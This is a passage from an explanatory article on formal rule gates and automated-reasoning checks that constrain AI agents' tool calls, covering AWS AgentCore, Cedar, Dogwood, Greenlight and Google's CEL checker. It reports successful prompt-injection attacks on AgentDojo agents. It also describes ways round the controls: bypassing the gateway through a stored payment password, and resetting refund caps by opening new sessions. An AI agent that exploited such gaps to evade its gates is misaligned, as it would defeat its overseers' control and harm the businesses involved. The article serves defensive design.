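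Mapping tool names to events is also a translation. Kekatos and colleagues classified tools by keywords, and an early version treated some unrelated Slack tools as approvals because their names contained the letters "ack". After they fixed this and a similar error, detection rose from 61.6 to 70.1 percent without changes to any formula. In a separate check, the keywords gave exactly the right classes for 47 of 54 hand-labelled tool names.

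Some violations cannot be detected from the structure of the tool calls. On R-Judge, a set of 571 labelled agent records, the general rules flagged 23.6 percent of the unsafe records and 16.3 percent of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involve leaked private information, false statements or bad advice, so recognising the harm requires reading the text.

### What the agent would have done next

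In 52.4 percent of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the last harmful call, usually one call earlier. In another 17.7 percent, it fired at that call. A gate could have intervened at those points, but it's unknown whether the attacks would then have failed, because the recorded agents never had to react to a refusal.

The false-alarm rate has the same limitation. When a gate flags a harmless payment, the customer's task might fail, or the agent might ask for approval and complete the payment one message later. Mondl and colleagues' rules had a 98 percent block rate on ordinary medical tasks, but the share of tasks that would have failed could be lower, because many of the refusals were for a missing confirmation that a running agent could have asked the doctor for.

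## Deployed services that use automated reasoning

Cedar, the language into which Mondl and colleagues translated their medical policy, is also used to control agents in a commercial product. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs other companies' agents on a platform called AgentCore, and in March 2026 it made a gate for the agents' tool calls generally available. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the gate works outside the agent's code and evaluates each request before allowing or denying access to a tool.

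AWS uses the term "automated reasoning" to advertise this gate and several related services. The term means using mathematical logic to determine what follows from a set of rules and facts. Google released a tool of this kind in August 2026. The services apply logic to different things, so customers need to know what a given service applies it to in order to tell what has been proved.

### The gate at AgentCore

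A Cedar policy consists of permits and forbids. The gate blocks any call that no rule permits, and a forbid overrides every permit, as Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026), in *Prove It, Part 2*, explain on AWS's site for startups. In slightly simplified Cedar, the shop might write:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount <= 200 };
```

AWS applies automated reasoning to such rules before they take effect. A customer can describe a rule in English, and AWS's software will draft it in Cedar. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the service then looks for rules that are too permissive or too restrictive, or that contain conditions nothing can satisfy. At runtime, the gate only has to evaluate the finished rules.

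These checks can miss a mistranslation, and AWS's own documentation contains one. In an example from *Understanding Cedar policies*, refunds are supposed to be "limited to $500 or less", but the Cedar rule's condition is `context.input.amount < 500`, which excludes a refund of exactly $500. A check for rules that allow every request or block every request would not flag this rule, because it allows some refunds and blocks others.

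### Rules about earlier calls

The shop's Cedar rule limits each refund but not the day's total, because Cedar evaluates one request at a time (InfoQ, 2026). In August 2026, AWS therefore released Dogwood, which extends Cedar with conditions on earlier calls. An example in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits a sale of shares only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares was given within the last hour. R1 has the same form but requires an identity check instead of an approval.

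Dogwood can also count earlier calls or add up their amounts, so it can express a cap on refunds. But its rules have access only to the history of the current session, and AWS documents several limits that affect such a cap:

| How AWS's history rules work | Consequence for the shop |
|---|---|
| The caller supplies the session's ID | A new session starts the refund total at zero |
| Changing a history rule ends all open sessions | An edit at noon erases the morning's totals |
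| A condition covers at most 24 hours | The shop can't set a weekly cap this way |
| A call's result enters the history when the call completes | A rule that adds up completed refunds may pass two simultaneous ones |

AWS warns that a limit on the number of calls applies only within a session. A customer who opens a second chat could get another 200 euros in refunds unless the shop's software gives both chats the same ID. The payment system is a safer place for the refund cap, because it can count refunds from every session.

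A gateway rule can also include a judge. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes how AWS's content filters return scores between 0 and 1, which the policy compares with thresholds. The shop could use such a score for R3, but the rule would then be only as reliable as the filter.

### Checking what the model writes

A gate on tool calls can't stop an assistant from promising a customer a ten-year warranty in a reply. AWS offers automated reasoning checks for such statements in Bedrock Guardrails, its collection of filters for model inputs and outputs. It first announced the checks in December 2024 (AWS, 2024). An AWS customer uploads a policy document, and the service turns it into variables and logical rules.

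Buliani and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that tells a customer that 30,000 dollars down on a 350,000-dollar house qualifies for a conventional mortgage, when the lender's policy requires at least 20 percent. Several language models translate the statement into values for the variables. If their translations disagree, the service returns "ambiguous" with two possible readings. If they agree, an SMT solver computes the down payment as 8.57 percent, finds the statement inconsistent with the policy, and reports the rule it breaks.

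The solver's step is a proof, but the models can agree on a wrong translation. On a public set of questions with conditional answers, AWS found that over 99 percent of the answers its system marked as valid were valid.

This figure doesn't measure the share of wrong answers that the service approves. Suppose the service checks 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and marks 500 correct answers and 5 wrong ones as valid. Just over 99 percent of its "valid" verdicts are then right, but it has approved a tenth of the wrong answers and failed to confirm 450 correct ones.

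The checks also only return a finding and don't block the reply. The shop's own program must then send the reply, rewrite it or ask the user a question, so customer 17 still gets the promise if the shop ignores the finding.

### Greenlight drafts the rules

In December 2026, AWS introduced Greenlight, a service for writing, checking and enforcing rules for agents. It is still in preview. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* describes how it works. A language model drafts rules from materials the customer selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Automated reasoning then flags rules that conflict and looks for ways the agent could reach resources outside its approved access. Before accepting a rule, the customer can see which recorded calls it would have blocked.

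Greenlight installs the approved rules at the AgentCore gateway or in Strands Box, an open-source sandbox. The rules are in Dogwood, and Strands Box allows nothing by default, according to DonanımHaber's *Kontrolden çıkan yapay zeka ajanları matematikle durdurulacak*.

If Greenlight finds a sequence of calls that breaks a rule, it shows the customer that sequence as a counterexample. The shop might, for instance, require an identity check before every refund and later add a tool that issues goodwill credits without one. If the shop's rule is that no money leaves without an identity check, a single call that pays out a credit would be a counterexample. Testing only the refund tool would not reveal it.

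If the assistant has habitually looked up records without an identity check, a model that drafts rules from its logs may write one that permits this, because the logs make it look normal. Someone who knows the business has to catch the mistake. Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* reports that Shawn Bice, AWS's vice president for AI services, also leaves it to people to resolve conflicts between departments such as legal and finance. AWS's announcement describes writing rules in minutes or hours, but Bice declined to give a general estimate of the time or cost.

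### Google's checker

Google's tool checks rules written in the Common Expression Language (CEL), which Kubernetes, a server manager, and other programs use to decide which requests to admit. Google built the tool because agents now write and revise such rules, and can produce one that passes all the existing tests but fails on other inputs (*Securing the agentic era*, 2026). The tool translates the rule into SMT and uses Z3 to search all inputs.

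In one example, an engineer assumes that every request uses either a high or a low port, a port being the number that directs network traffic to a program:

port > 1024 ∨ port ≤ 80

To test whether this is always true, Z3 looks for a port that makes it false:

port ≤ 1024 ∧ port > 80

The 944 ports from 81 to 1024 all satisfy this second formula, and Z3 returns 81. Tests with ports 80 and 8080 would have passed.

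The check is useful when one rule handles low ports and another handles high ones, because it shows that a request on port 81 falls under neither. Whether that gap is a fault depends on what the engineer wanted. A gate whose only condition is always true would admit every request.

To check whether a policy admits requests it shouldn't, the engineer states assumptions about a request and the result the policy must give. In Google's example, the policy must refuse any request that has no approval and doesn't come from an administrator. Z3 finds such a request that the policy admits, because the policy's first rule lets any program with special privileges into production.

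The tool can also compare two versions of a rule. In Google's example, a rule allows ports 80 and 443 only in production. An agent shortens the rule but leaves out a pair of brackets, and Z3 finds that the new version also allows port 443 outside production. The shop could use the same function to compare two independent drafts of R2.

Google promises that every violation the tool reports is real. If a possible violation depends on a function the tool has no model of, such as one that detects private data, the tool reports "inconclusive". Google also limits how deeply the tool searches nested data, so even when it finds no violation, one may exist below that depth. The tool checks rules during development and doesn't stop an agent itself. The program that evaluates the rules has to enforce them.

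### Two descriptions of the same proof

AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, made the strongest claim for Greenlight when he introduced it. ITWeb quotes him as saying that mathematical logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to break a specified rule. Computertrends reports a narrower claim from Bice, that the proof applies only to the policies and the system that the customer has specified and modelled.

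If a "specified rule" means the finished formula, a product can enforce it consistently and still not enforce what the customer meant. The gate evaluates `amount < 500` the same way every time, and no prompt can make it accept 501. But the customer specified the rule in English, and the translation into logic may be wrong, as TecnoAndroid's *Amazon Web Services, agenti IA affidabili solo nel 35% dei casi* points out.

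A buyer can therefore rely on Bice's version. Oracle describes its approach similarly, saying that formal policy verification checks structured action plans against formal policies but doesn't prove that the model or the whole system is correct.

A gate cannot fully enforce even Bice's favourite example, his suggestion that an airline could give its agent the rule never to leave a passenger stranded. The gate can refuse to cancel a booking until the passenger has a seat on another flight. But if a storm grounds every plane, blocking calls won't help, because no tool call will get the passenger home.

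Garman also argued that an agent with an error rate of 0.1 percent per step has about a 35 percent chance of completing a 1,000-step task. The chance is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 36.8 percent, if errors are independent and a single one ruins the task. The calculation describes a hypothetical agent, although TecnoAndroid's headline presents the result as a fact about real ones. A gate would improve the figure only by preventing errors that break a rule. For example, it would not stop an agent from booking a permitted flight on the wrong day unless a rule covered dates.

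### Every effect has to pass through the gate

All the guarantees for running agents depend on complete mediation, which means that every effect passes through the gate and the agent can't alter it. Whether this holds depends on networks, passwords and software, not on the rules.

*Agent Safety is a Box* (Brooker, 2026), written by an AWS engineer, describes how AWS runs the agent in an isolated environment whose only opening is the gateway, with network controls meant to stop it from sending data anywhere else. According to UA.News' *AWS launches Greenlight service for controlling AI agents*, Strands Box keeps the rules in a separate engine, where the agent cannot see or modify them.

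The customer's setup can still let an agent bypass the gateway. If the shop runs its assistant on its own server and stores the payment system's password there, the assistant can pay refunds without the gateway. In 2026, misconfigured test environments let agents reach real systems that their developers had thought were inaccessible. A shop can reduce the risk by giving the password only to the gateway and then testing whether the agent's environment allows a direct connection to the payment system.

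History rules also depend on a token that AWS uses to connect the calls in a session. AWS's own components pass the token along automatically, but if a request also travels through the shop's own server, the shop has to write code that forwards the token. History rules don't control requests between a gateway and an agent that run in different AWS accounts or regions.

Brooker notes that limiting an agent to certain tools works only if the agent can't use those tools to cause unintended side effects. For tools that run scripts, AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes a system in which scripts have no direct access to the computer. To read a file or restart a service, a script must call an operation that the system provides, and the system checks each call against a Cedar policy.

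### What nobody has measured yet

A search found no independent measurements of these services. The 99 percent figure comes from AWS and covers statements in text, so it isn't evidence about tool calls. Neither AWS nor Google appears to have published how often agents with these guardrails still cause incidents, or how that rate compares with similar agents without them.

The share of legitimate calls that the gates block is also missing. It could be high at first, because a gate that denies by default blocks any legitimate call its authors forgot to permit. Customers can estimate it by using an AgentCore mode that records what a rule would decide without enforcing it. Employees could then examine the calls that the rule would have denied.

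So far, companies mainly have plans for Greenlight. Help Net Security reports that Delta Air Lines plans to use it to verify that its agents follow airline policies, and that LoanLogics, which sells mortgage-auditing software, wants to check its agents against thousands of lenders' policies. TecnoAndroid reports that Delta is already trying the service on rebookings, but UA.News, relaying *Fortune*, lists the airline among companies that are considering it. AWS had not published prices at the launch, according to ENTER.CO's *AWS Greenlight*.
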